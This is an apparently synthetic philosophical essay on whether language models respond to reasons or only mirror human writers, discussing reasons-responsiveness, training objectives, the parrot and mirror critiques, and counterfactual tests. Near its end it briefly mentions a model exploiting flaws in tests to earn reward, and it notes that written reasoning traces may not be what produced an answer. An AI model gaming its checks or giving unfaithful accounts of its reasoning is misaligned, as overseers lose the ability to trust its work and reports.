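# The objection that language models only mirror human responses to reasons

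## What does it mean to respond to a reason, and what does a language model learn from text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people, who often give reasons, weigh them and draw conclusions. Current models give reasons too, and often answer well when a user asks whether an argument is valid or why a bridge needs expansion joints. One objection holds that people responded to reasons and wrote down the results, and that the model only reproduces patterns in what they wrote. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what responding to a reason involves and what a model learns from text.

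### Reasons and causes

Suppose Ruth is baking a cake for Daniel, who is allergic to walnuts. His allergy is a *normative reason* for her to leave walnuts out, meaning a fact that counts in favour of doing so. There are also normative reasons for beliefs. The fact that Daniel told Ruth about his allergy is a reason for her to believe he has it. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains. Some add that a fact can bear on what a person ought to do only if it lies within her view of the situation.

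If Ruth leaves the walnuts out because Daniel is allergic, then his allergy is also her *motivating reason*, the consideration in the light of which she acts. If the cake has no walnuts because she forgot to buy any, her forgetting explains why they are missing, but it is a mere cause because she did not act in the light of it. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives an example in which the same fact is a mere cause in one case and a motivating reason in another. Someone who misses a lecture because he overslept did not miss it *for* that reason, but if he keeps oversleeping, he may go to the doctor for that reason.

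A motivating reason need not be a good one. Ruth may have confused Daniel with his brother, who is the one with the allergy. She then acts in the light of something false, and no fact about Daniel's health favours what she does. (Philosophers disagree over whether to call a false consideration a reason or only an apparent reason. Little here depends on it.)

Now suppose that Ruth doesn't know about any allergy and leaves the walnuts out because they are expensive. Daniel's allergy is a reason to leave them out, so she acts in accordance with that reason, but not because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a political example in which a corrupt Chancellor introduces a sugar tax that would reduce child obesity, but does so to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Some philosophers also require a person to respond to the reason *as such*, so rescuing a child from a fire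 only for the reward would not count.

To tell these cases apart, we have to ask what Ruth would have done if the facts had been different, because the cake is the same in each. Suppose walnuts had been cheap. If Ruth left them out only to save money, she would have used them and made Daniel ill. If she left them out because she knew of his allergy, she would still have done so, whatever they cost.

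### Recognising a reason and acting on it

The best-known account of reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to let them change what one believes or does, relies on such "what if" questions. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012, first published 1998) ask what sort of control over an action makes a person responsible for it. Their first approximation is that the action must come from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer (2010) explains in *Precis of My Way* that "mechanism" means roughly how the action came about, for instance through ordinary deliberation rather than hypnosis. To test whether a mechanism is reasons-responsive, one holds it fixed, imagines different reasons, and considers whether the agent would choose differently.

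The account has two parts, which Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, state exactly.

*Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons. To be receptive, an agent must recognise sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least some possible situations where such a reason exists and the same kind of mechanism operates. These situations must also form an understandable pattern. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50, but would have seen a price of $5 million as sufficient reason not to buy. If you would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, your recognition that $5 million is too much starts to look like an accident.

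*Reactivity* is the ability to turn a recognised reason into a choice and then into action. The standard here is much lower, requiring only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

If responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it. But responding to a reason in just one possible situation is too little. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* discusses a shoplifter who would have refrained from stealing in some possible situation, but whose responses to reasons follow a strange pattern. Few people would hold him responsible on that basis. Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on a middle standard, regular receptivity with weak reactivity. To defend requiring only weak reactivity, they claimed that reactivity is "all of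 a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. Many critics reject that claim.

Todd and Tognazzini found a gap in the receptivity half of the account. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he inexplicably cannot see this about yours. His receptivity is regular in almost every case, so the account implies that he is responsible for slapping you, even though he could not recognise the one reason that counted. Replying that such a pattern is not understandable would, however, clear Tony of responsibility for slapping other people too, which seems just as wrong. The last repair they consider is to require that the agent could have recognised the reason actually present in the case. This seems right, and it applies well beyond Tony. A good record across many cases is evidence of a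 general capacity, but it does not settle whether a given answer came from that capacity.

Both parts apply to belief too. In an example from *Responding to Skepticism about Doxastic Agency* (McCormick, 2018), you believe that Pluto is a planet, and someone shows you recent articles by respected scientists who deny it. Receptivity is seeing that the articles count against your belief, and reactivity is changing your mind. A person can be receptive without being reactive. For example, Ruth might admit that a letter from Daniel's doctor is strong evidence and still think he is just fussy.

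One large difference between belief and action is that, on most accounts, beliefs respond only to reasons that bear on truth. If you offered Ruth a thousand pounds to believe that Daniel has no allergy, she would have a practical reason to believe it, but she could not form the belief in order to collect the money. McCormick argues that philosophers have dismissed the opposite view too quickly, but reports that it is a minority position. She also describes sceptics, including Kieran Setiya, who deny that believing is something we actively do, because they think a belief is a standing condition and not an event. But Setiya accepts that people believe things for reasons, so we can ask whether a system's answers depend on the evidence without first deciding whether belief is a kind of action.

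### Predicting the next token

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numerical *weights*. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network did, and repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

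For a text of *N* tokens the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually occurred:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

The bar means "given", so *p* is the probability of token *i* given all the tokens before it. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.95, that token adds about 0.05 to the sum (with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss is therefore low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens the writer used, and it rises sharply when the model gives one of them a probability near zero.

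Nothing in this formula mentions reasons or truth. Even so, a good prediction can depend on following an argument. Take these two lines:

> The nuts are in the red tin or the blue tin, and they are not in the red one.
> So the tin with the nuts is blue.

Just before the last word, a model can use general knowledge of English to predict a colour, and the first line narrows the choice to two. A model that uses only this information might give each colour a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that also uses the word "not" correctly can give "blue" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. A fixed preference for either colour does not help, because the last word would have been "red" if the first line had ended "not in the blue one". Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, which here means towards some process that gets the right colour from the first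 line.

A model may predict the correct colour without following the argument. In both versions, the correct colour is the one that occurs only once in the first line, so a model could find it by counting. A single correct completion is therefore weak evidence that the model follows the argument. Counting no longer works if the text includes the clause "and the blue tin has a dent in the lid". Variety in the training texts favours following the argument, because the more ways writers phrase such arguments, the fewer shortcuts succeed on all of them.

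The formula also scores the model against the word that the writer chose. If a careless writer had ended the second line with "red", a model that expected the valid conclusion would have had the higher loss on that line. The objection starts from the fact that pretraining rewards following an argument only as far as human writers followed it.

The fact that a model was pretrained to predict text does not yet establish that it only mirrors human responses to reasons. Millière and Buckner describe a *redescription fallacy*, in which people infer that because developers pretrain a model to minimise prediction error, it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. It also ignores all later training. Inferring real reasoning from low prediction error would be no safer. In their view, analysing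 the conditions of pretraining is often not enough to determine what a model can do, and researchers have to study the trained model itself, through controlled tests of its behaviour and experiments on its internal workings.

### What later training adds

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. If a user types a question, a base model may well add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers make the model usable through *post-training*. They first train it further on chosen examples of prompts and good responses, then adjust it using people's rankings of alternative responses, so that it comes to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

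The most advanced models also learn, in a further stage of training, to write a series of intermediate steps, called a "reasoning trace", before they answer. Developers commonly train them on problems with checkable results, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reward the model when its final answer is correct.

These stages differ in how far they depart from imitation. Training on chosen examples is still imitation, but of better material. Training on rankings rewards answers people prefer rather than correct predictions of a writer's next word, so the model can score well with sentences that no one has written. Rewarding correct results departs further from imitation, because correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests, does not depend on what any person wrote or liked. Current models are therefore not pure imitators, and an argument based only on the next-token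 objective applies only to the base model.

Post-training does not prove that models respond to reasons, because people may prefer an answer that sounds confident. Reasoning traces also call for caution, because a trace that reads like an argument may not be what produced the answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. In some experiments, models even did better after training on traces that made no sense.

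### Why it matters

Many philosophers tie agency to responsiveness to reasons. In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview with Mölder (2025), the philosopher of language and mind Emma Borg says that to be an agent is to be able to respond appropriately to reasons, and that praise and blame would make little sense without that ability. Whether a language model has this ability also affects which criticisms of it are appropriate. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes the *irrational*, which falls short of the norms of rationality, from the *arational*, to which those norms do not apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, and a toaster is arational. If a language model is also arational, a contradiction in its output is a product defect, and it makes no sense to call the model unreasonable.

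*Against Coercion* (2026) applies Fischer and Ravizza's notion to language models and suggests that current ones arguably show some reasons-responsiveness. It requires only the weak kind, though, and the shoplifter example shows how little that can amount to. A model might well count as weakly responsive and still recognise reasons in such an odd pattern that nobody should rely on it.

Responding to reasons may also involve being answerable for what one says. Fischer lists a view on which people are responsible for their behaviour to the extent that others can legitimately ask them to explain it. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats meaning as part of a "game of giving and asking for reasons", in which speakers take on commitments by making claims, and others keep track of those commitments. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) discusses his account in connection with language models, and notes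 that sceptics about the moral agency of machines think these systems can at best act in accordance with reasons. Borg thinks that the sentences a model produces are meaningful, but that the model is a questionable conversational partner because it aims at what is predictable and likely, not at truth. Her description fits a model that has only been pretrained better than one that has since been rewarded for correct answers, although a response can please the people who rank it without being true.

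Someone who asks a chatbot for a cake recipe for a guest with a walnut allergy is in much the same position as Daniel. The recipe may contain no walnuts because of the allergy, or because most cake recipes contain none. In the second case, the guest can safely eat this cake but would be at risk if the user asked for a dish that usually contains walnuts. The chatbot would also be wrong if it said it had left out walnuts because of the allergy, even though the allergy is a good reason to leave them out.

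## What does the objection claim?

Suppose a chatbot leaves walnuts out of a recipe for a guest who is allergic to them. Critics who think language models only mirror people agree that this is the right answer, but they deny that the model deserves credit for it, because of how it learned to give such answers. No author states this argument in full under a name such as "derived rationality", so the version below combines claims from several authors.

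1. People wrote the training texts, largely in response to reasons.
2. Training a model to fit these texts rewards sensitivity to whatever predicts the next token.
3. The features that predict the next token accompany reasons but are not themselves reasons.
4. So the model's apparent rationality is derived. It has this rationality only because the writers had their own.

### The steps of the argument

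The first premise needs the word "largely" because people also write out of habit or anger, and their reasons may be bad. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) remark in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. Astrologers wrongly treat the position of Mars as a reason to expect a quarrel, and a model that fits their texts will learn to write as if it were one.

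The second premise follows from the loss formula, but "whatever predicts the next token" can include the reason itself. In the example of the two tins, a model could learn to predict "blue" from the statement that rules out the red tin, or merely by counting colours. The second premise is consistent with both.

The third premise rules out the reason itself as a predictive feature, and the first two premises do not support this. If the third premise means that only *some* predictive features merely accompany reasons, it is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The argument is stronger if the premise means that all of them do, but someone has to show this by studying trained models.

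*Against Coercion* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts about training. It argues that a model must be able to track people's reasons to handle demanding conversations with them, and that a system that can respond to other people's reasons might also respond to its own. But "reasons" here means what users want, and it is possible to know what moves someone without being moved by it. A historian can predict what an astrologer will conclude from the position of Mars without thinking that its position is a reason to conclude anything.

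The historian's case suggests a better defence of the third premise. Perhaps the writer's *opinion* about what favours a conclusion, rather than the fact that favours it, predicts the next word. The two usually coincide, since people are often right about what favours a conclusion. But when the writer makes a mistake, pretraining rewards the model for predicting that mistake.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish that the model's rationality is derived. They show at most that the model tracks correlates of reasons, and a system that did only that might have no rationality at all, derived or not. To reach their conclusion, the critics also need a claim about whose rationality it is.

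### Parrots and mirrors

Comparing language models to parrots helped make the objection widely known. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which discussed early models such as BERT and GPT-3, described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using information about how words combine but "without any reference to meaning". The paper called such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means involving chance).

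They support this description with a theoretical argument and an experimental one. The theoretical argument is that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. Readers still find the output coherent because they are so used to working out what a speaker intends that they do it even when there is no speaker. The experimental argument rests on earlier studies in which researchers removed "spurious cues" from tests of language understanding and found that the systems had been relying on them. These experiments show how certain models got certain answers, while the theoretical argument would apply even to a model that relied on no such cues.

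The philosopher Shannon Vallor prefers the image of a mirror, which she develops in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). *In a Mirror, Dimly*, her lecture on the book, compares the learning algorithm to polished glass, the data to light, and the model's output to the image. In her view, the replies sound intelligent because they reflect data from intelligent beings, but a reflection of a mind does not think, just as a reflection of a flame does not burn. She says the comparison fits best where a system learns from large amounts of data that people produced.

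A model that stitches phrases together haphazardly, like a parrot, should often argue badly. Vallor's comparison to a mirror would apply even to a model that made no mistakes, because a good mirror reproduces everything it can show of a face without containing one. In an interview with New Humanist, she says that these systems only mirror common patterns, even when they answer correctly.

Her evidence there comes from a well-known puzzle about taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. When researchers asked models only how to take a goat across in a boat, even the latest models of the time suggested many pointless trips back and forth. This is good evidence that the models were following the familiar puzzle instead of the question they were asked, but much weaker evidence about how they reach correct answers. People also sometimes answer the question they expected, which doesn't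 show that they never think about questions.

The comparison with a reflected flame doesn't settle the matter either. The reflection gives no heat because a mirror copies only how things look, but some properties survive copying. A copy of a valid proof, for example, is still valid. The critics need to show that the capacity to respond to reasons is lost in copying, as the flame's heat is.

### Associations in place of inference

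Floridi and colleagues ask whether language models perform *abduction*, reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. If you come home to a wet lawn, you may infer that it rained, although someone might have run a sprinkler. A careful reasoner compares such explanations and accepts the best one. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only generate text from learned associations, and that their output looks like abduction because the human texts they learned from encode that kind of reasoning.

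They imagine a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model replies that the battery may be weak, because cold makes batteries less efficient, or that the engine oil may have thickened. It ends by saying that, based on the user's description, the battery is the most likely explanation. A mechanic might say the same, but they say the model has processed many explanations of car trouble and is stringing together probable sentences, and that it gives a verdict because people tend to finish such answers that way.

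The final verdict is the best part of the example because the user mentioned only the cold. If she had added that the headlights were bright and the engine turned over briskly, a mechanic would have stopped suspecting the battery. A model that still gave the same diagnosis would be copying the form of a diagnosis. But Floridi and colleagues made up this exchange and do not report what any model does with the extra details, so the example illustrates their claim without testing it.

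They write that people who see smoke infer a real fire, while a model predicts the word "fire" in a sentence. But they also concede that a model will name fire as a possible cause of smoke, and will mean it causally, because it has learned the causal relation as an association between words. It lacks experience of the world, such as pushing a cup off a table and seeing it fall, and it can't check its explanations unless developers add other tools. These limitations are real, but someone who has only read about volcanoes can still infer an eruption from a report of falling ash.

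Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes a similar case in mathematical terms. Højer treats a model as a *finite-order Markov kernel*, a function that takes text up to some maximum length and returns a probability for each possible next token. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities the function has captured, with no guarantee of logical consistency. But this description does not tell us how a model arrives at its probabilities. It would also fit a program that ran a proof checker on the text and gave a probability of 0.99 to whatever logically followed.

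### Reasons as reasons

Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) is mainly about moral responsibility. He argues that an agent is responsible for its actions only if it can commit itself to them. To do so, it must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and be able to regard its actions as its own. He claims that language models meet neither condition.

He denies that reasoning models deliberate. He says such a model may produce several explanations and select the most frequent, but it does not recognise and evaluate "reasons as reasons". Selecting the most frequent answer is a real technique, but the count takes place after the model has written the candidate answers. It therefore doesn't show whether the model weighed reasons while writing them, just as counting a jury's votes doesn't show whether the jurors weighed the evidence.

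In an appendix, Keshet answers several objections. One appeals to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom it is enough that we can usefully treat a system as having beliefs and desires. Keshet replies that this helps us predict the system but does not show what it is. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, and he tells them that matching inputs to outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. (Functionalists also care about causes inside the system, so his reply deals with only part of their view.)

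In the reply most relevant to reasons, which concerns Fischer and Ravizza, Keshet accepts that the freedom needed for responsibility may be responsiveness to reasons. He says that models fail this standard because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But Fischer and Ravizza's test depends on what a mechanism would do if the reasons were different, and Keshet reports no such comparison. A mechanism that developed by learning correlations might pass or fail this test.

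He does describe a possible failure, in which a model says in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, defends breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. This need not be a fault, since some promises ought to be broken. We would have to know whether the two situations differed in a relevant way.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) has more systematic evidence. It compares the moral justifications that models give with the actions they choose, using a scale on which appeals to universal principles rank high. Some models gave high-ranking justifications for low-ranking choices, so the principles they cited probably do not explain those choices. All the models also reasoned in almost the same way across dilemmas, much more uniformly than people do, which may reflect a fixed style rather than attention to each case. However, only some models showed the mismatch, and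 even in those models, an unstated reason may explain the choice.

### Does rationality work like meaning?

The distinction between original and derived *intentionality*, the property of being about something, comes from the philosopher John Searle's work. Keshet explains it with two examples. When you see a dog and think "there is a dog in the yard", your thought has original, or *intrinsic*, intentionality, since it is about the dog whether or not anyone interprets it. When a thermometer shows 22°C, the reading has derived intentionality, since it is about the temperature only because people designed the device to measure it and read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken, but it has not made a mistake.

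Jafarov (2019), in a Heidelberg dissertation on Searle, lists *as-if* intentionality as a further category, as when we say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. This is only a manner of speaking, whereas words on a page really do mean something, although their meaning comes from us. Keshet calls the intentionality of language models derived, but Floridi and colleagues, who write of an abductive "appearance", and Vallor, who writes of a reflection that does not think, describe something closer to the as-if kind. If a model's rationality is only as-if, the model has no rationality, not even borrowed rationality.

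It is unclear whether Searle's distinction applies to rationality. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of teaching notes, uses the example of a chess computer that seems to want to take a bishop. The notes suggest that any intentionality this computer has probably depends on that of its programmers. Its strength at chess does not depend on its programmers in the same way, since chess programs can beat the people who wrote them. People could change what "22" on a thermometer means by agreeing to read it as thirty degrees, but they could not make a weak chess program strong by agreeing that it was.

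Being responsive to reasons seems more like being good at chess. Whether a chatbot leaves out walnuts because of an allergy depends partly on what it would do if there were no allergy, and interpreting its output differently doesn't change what it would do.

Derived meaning might still matter indirectly. To respond to Daniel's allergy as a reason, a system has to recognise the allergy. If anything in a language model is about allergies only because its users interpret it that way, perhaps the model cannot recognise one. This is the best argument from Searle's distinction to the objection, but it needs the further premise that only a system with original intentionality can recognise a reason. Keshet defends a similar premise, but about making commitments rather than recognising reasons.

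Text may also be unable to pass on a writer's connection to the world. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone who saw a dog and someone who did not can write exactly the same sentence. Whatever connects the first writer's words to the dog belongs to the writer and leaves no trace in the text. If rationality is like this, a model could not inherit the writers' rationality from its training texts, and would either have its own or have none.

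A thing can get a property from something else in more than one way. A stone beside a fire gets its warmth from the fire, but the warmth is then the stone's own and lasts for a while after the fire goes out. A thermometer's reading, by contrast, has meaning only within the human practice of reading thermometers. Models learned from people, which shows that they depend on people in the first way, but the conclusion that their rationality is not their own follows only if they depend on people in the second way.

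### Three versions of the objection

The critics make three different claims, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

According to the *proxy version*, the model tracks correlates of reasons rather than the reasons themselves. This is a claim about how a trained model works, so experiments can support or refute it. The tests with spurious cues and the puzzle about the goat both support it, at least for the models tested.

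The claim that models track correlates of reasons could be true even if the other two claims were false. Suppose developers reward a model for choosing correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and the correct answer is always the longest. The model learns to pick the longest answer, so it is tracking a correlate of correctness. But it did not get this habit from any writer's good judgement, and training on human text does not explain it.

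According to the *origin version*, a model's rationality belongs to the people it learned from, whatever the model tracks. Vallor's comparison of models to mirrors expresses this idea, as do comparisons of models to libraries. No test score could refute it, because the claim is about who an ability belongs to, not how well it works. To defend it, a critic has to explain what makes rationality one's own, and why people who learned from others have their own rationality but models do not.

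A flow chart that a doctor draws for her nurses shows how the origin version could be true on its own. The chart assigns treatments based on the right symptoms, not mere correlates of them. Any explanation of why the patients recover would have to mention that the chart branches on those symptoms, but the medical judgement is still the doctor's.

The more modest *superfluity version* is that training on human text already explains how the model behaves, so there is no need to suppose that it responds to reasons. This is a debunking argument, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If a student's exam repeats ten questions from a book of model answers, her marks give us no reason to think that she understands the subject, because memory could explain them. She may still understand it and be able to work from the reasons themselves.

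The superfluity version assumes that explaining a model's answers by its training competes with explaining them by its responsiveness to reasons. Sometimes the two explanations do compete, as with the student. But a child whose lessons taught her to add gets her sums right both because of the lessons and because she can now add. Floridi and colleagues say that a model's answers look abductive because of the texts it learned from. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the texts taught the model only what abduction looks like.

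### Which models does the argument cover?

The numbered argument covers only training that fits a model to text, and some of the critics' claims are not true of training by reward.

Keshet writes that "Sampling is not used during training". *Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. His statement is correct for pretraining, where the context is always the writer's actual words and never the model's own. But reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers it has written by sampling. Keshet extends his conclusion to reasoning models, but the methods he discusses are prompting, voting among answers and searching through alternatives, which people can all apply to a finished model. He does not discuss training by reward. His claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model does not depend on sampling, so it needs a separate answer.

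Floridi and colleagues limit their claim to models that complete text token by token, and they take no position on future systems. They include GPT-5.1 because the hidden reasoning it writes before answering also consists of predicted tokens. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* likewise notes that reasoning models run the same loop as ordinary ones. This is true, but the loop is only how a model produces its output, and models that share it can be trained with different rewards. A model rewarded for writing programs that work still writes them one token at a time. Floridi and colleagues overlook these rewards when they say that newer GPT models added nothing extraordinary except scale and a wider range of data.

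In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) objects to this later training. Some norms, such as not asserting things without evidence, are boundaries that an agent must not trade against other goals. But training on human preferences combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. Sarma concludes that the resulting system can imitate commitment to a norm but cannot have it, much as a courtroom recording can repeat a witness's statement without being obliged to tell the truth.

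This is a different objection, because it would apply equally to a system that had never processed any human writing. It also assumes that the finished model is still maximising the score, but in ordinary use the weights are fixed and the model calculates no reward as it writes. We cannot tell from the form of the score whether training left the finished model with boundaries that it will not trade away.

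The proxy version is the easiest of the three to extend to training by reward. Such training favours whatever earns the reward, so a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to exploit a flaw in them instead of writing a good program. The superfluity version has to cite the rewards as well as the text. The origin version is harder to extend, because a program can pass its tests even if no one has ever written one like it. Its defenders could reply that people designed the tests, or that rewards only select among habits the model had already picked up from human text. The second reply is a factual claim about training, and the four steps of the argument provide no evidence for it.

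## How does tracking a reason differ from tracking something that merely goes with it?

According to the proxy version of the objection, a language model tracks things that correlate with reasons instead of the reasons themselves. Suppose a host asks a chatbot whether she can serve marzipan, a paste of ground almonds and sugar, to her friend Maya, who is allergic to almonds. The chatbot tells her not to. It may have given this advice because marzipan contains something that makes Maya ill, or because the host used the word "allergic" and replies to messages with that word in the training texts usually advise against the dish. The word itself is not a reason to avoid a dish, since Maya can safely eat lemon sorbet however often the host mentions her allergy.

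In most conversations, both explanations predict the same advice. To choose between them, we need to know what it means to track one feature rather than another when the two nearly always occur together.

### Flies, foxes and black specks

Philosophers have worked on a similar question in the theory of mental content, which asks what makes a thought about one thing and not another. Some of them hold that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox seen at a distance in poor light can cause the same thought. We want to say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog, so the theory must explain why her thought meant "dog" and was false, rather than "dog or fox" and was true. A theory that cannot explain this implies that nobody ever mistakes one thing for another. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it. The Stanford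 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

Fred Dretske proposed that a learning period settles what a thought means. A teacher shows the learner real dogs in good light, and keeps foxes and stuffed dogs away, until some state in the learner's brain responds reliably to dogs. On this view, if a fox later triggers that state, the learner has made a mistake. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which a child stops learning a word. He also pointed out that a fox passing by just before the lessons ended would have triggered the same state, so we could equally say that the learner had learned to respond to dogs or foxes. The theory can't appeal to the fact that the teacher meant dogs, because it would then explain the learner's thoughts by relying on the teacher's.

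A language model avoids the first objection more easily than a child does, since developers usually stop changing its weights before they release it, but it still faces the second. If every training text containing the word "allergic" had been about a dangerous dish, the training would not settle whether the model had learned to respond to the word or to the danger.

Many philosophers appeal instead to function, or what a state is *for*. In an example that Millière and Buckner discuss, flies, and sometimes bees, cause a certain state in a frog's brain. If frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, then a bee sets it off by mistake. Training might give a language model's states functions in a similar way. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that training keeps weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits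 that help animals survive. They note that mutations, unlike changes to weights, are random, but they doubt that this difference matters.

Suppose that all the small black specks around a frog are flies, and all the flies are small black specks. Any mechanism that catches the flies will also catch the specks, and Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that selection cannot distinguish catching flies from catching specks. *Darwin and Disjunction* argues instead that a state solves a problem of survival only under some descriptions, and that parts of biology, such as foraging theory, depend on this. That may be right about frogs, since the specks feed them only because they are flies. But success in pretraining is just a low loss, so if the word "allergic" and the danger always occurred together, responding to either would lower the loss by the same amount.

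According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no generally accepted solution. The proxy version doesn't need one, for two reasons. First, words and dangers don't always occur together in real texts. Second, we want to know what the chatbot's advice depends on, and we can often find that out without a theory of what its internal states mean.

### Changing one thing at a time

We can find out whether the advice depends on the danger or on the word by changing each while keeping the other the same. Two dishes and two descriptions of Maya's condition give four messages.

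| Message | Advice if the system tracks the danger | Advice if it tracks the word |
|---|---|---|
| Maya is allergic to almonds. Can I serve her marzipan? | Don't serve it | Don't serve it |
| Maya is allergic to almonds. Can I serve her lemon sorbet? | Serve it | Don't serve it |
| Almonds make Maya's throat swell. Can I serve her marzipan? | Don't serve it | Serve it |
| Almonds make Maya's throat swell. Can I serve her lemon sorbet? | Serve it | Serve it |

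The systems would respond differently only to the two middle messages. The one about the swollen throat shows why the difference matters, because a system that tracked the word would tell the host to go ahead.

A model tracks a cue rather than a reason if its verdict changes when only the cue changes and stays the same when only the reason changes. The proxy version of the objection is the claim that for every reason a model seems to respond to, there is some cue, or mixture of cues, that it tracks in this way. Because the claim covers every such reason, a single bad answer about sorbet would not establish it. A model can also respond partly to the reason and partly to a cue. For example, it might usually get the sorbet right but warn against it more often when the message contains the word "allergic".

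Linguists use the same method to study grammar. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". A model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is", because "cabinet" is singular. In many such tests, current models match the verb to its subject.

Passing such a test rules out only the cue that the researchers varied. A system that ignored the word "allergic" might still rely on how close a food's name appears to a symptom's name in the message, and researchers would need a different pair of messages to find out. Researchers' own instruments can also rely on the wrong cue. Millière and Buckner report on *probes*, small programs that learn to read a feature from a model's internal activity. Probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same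 statements. They had apparently picked up a correlate of truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. As a model passes tests that vary more unrelated cues, its success becomes harder to explain by proxies, but no finite number of tests can rule out every proxy.

Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem relies on a related comparison. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule makes people think of a zebra, but only because real zebras make them think of one. If zebras stopped causing the thought, painted mules would stop too, but zebras would still cause it even if nobody painted a mule. So the thought is about zebras.

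Fodor added that this dependence must hold in the present, not just in the past. A dog may salivate at a bell because food used to come with it, but that history doesn't make salivating a thought about food. Similarly, the word "allergic" may affect the chatbot only because real dangers led people to write it. If the word would have the same effect now with no danger present, the chatbot tracks the word rather than the danger, whatever the history.

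### What training rewards

Critics sometimes assume that a system that learns from statistics will track cues that merely go with a reason, rather than the reason itself. A made-up example shows when this would happen and when it would not.

Suppose the training texts contain many messages about guests and dishes, each followed by a writer's verdict, "serve it" or "don't". The dish is dangerous in half of them. The word "allergic" appears in 95% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones. Whether or not the word appears, the writers give the right verdict 90% of the time and the wrong one by mistake 10% of the time.

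Now take a predictor that can detect only the word. The verdict that the word suggests will be the writer's verdict if the word matches the danger and the writer doesn't slip, or if the word fails to match and the writer does slip:

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

This predictor can do no better than give that verdict a probability of 0.86. A predictor that can tell whether the dish is dangerous can give the right verdict a probability of 0.90. If a verdict occurs with frequency *p*, and the predictor gives it exactly that probability, the average loss is

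$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The loss here is measured in *bits*, using base-2 logarithms, so predicting a coin toss gives a loss of one bit (0.69 with natural logarithms). The predictor that detects the word has a loss of 0.58 bits, and the one that detects the danger has a loss of 0.47. Training pushes the weights towards lower loss, so it favours detecting the danger if the network can learn to do so.

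Once a predictor detects the danger, the word is of no further use to it, because the writers slip equally often with and without the word. The danger *screens off* the word from the verdict. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, define this relation for probabilities in general. Writing *V* for the verdict, *R* for the danger and *C* for the word, it means that

$$P(V \mid R, C) = P(V \mid R)$$

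and that the same holds when the danger is absent. Screening off also clears up a puzzle about correlates. Someone who overheard only the word "allergic" across a noisy kitchen would have a genuine reason to suspect a danger, because the two so often go together. When she knows what Maya can't eat and what is in the dish, the word gives her no further reason. Whether something is a reason or a mere correlate can depend on what else a person knows.

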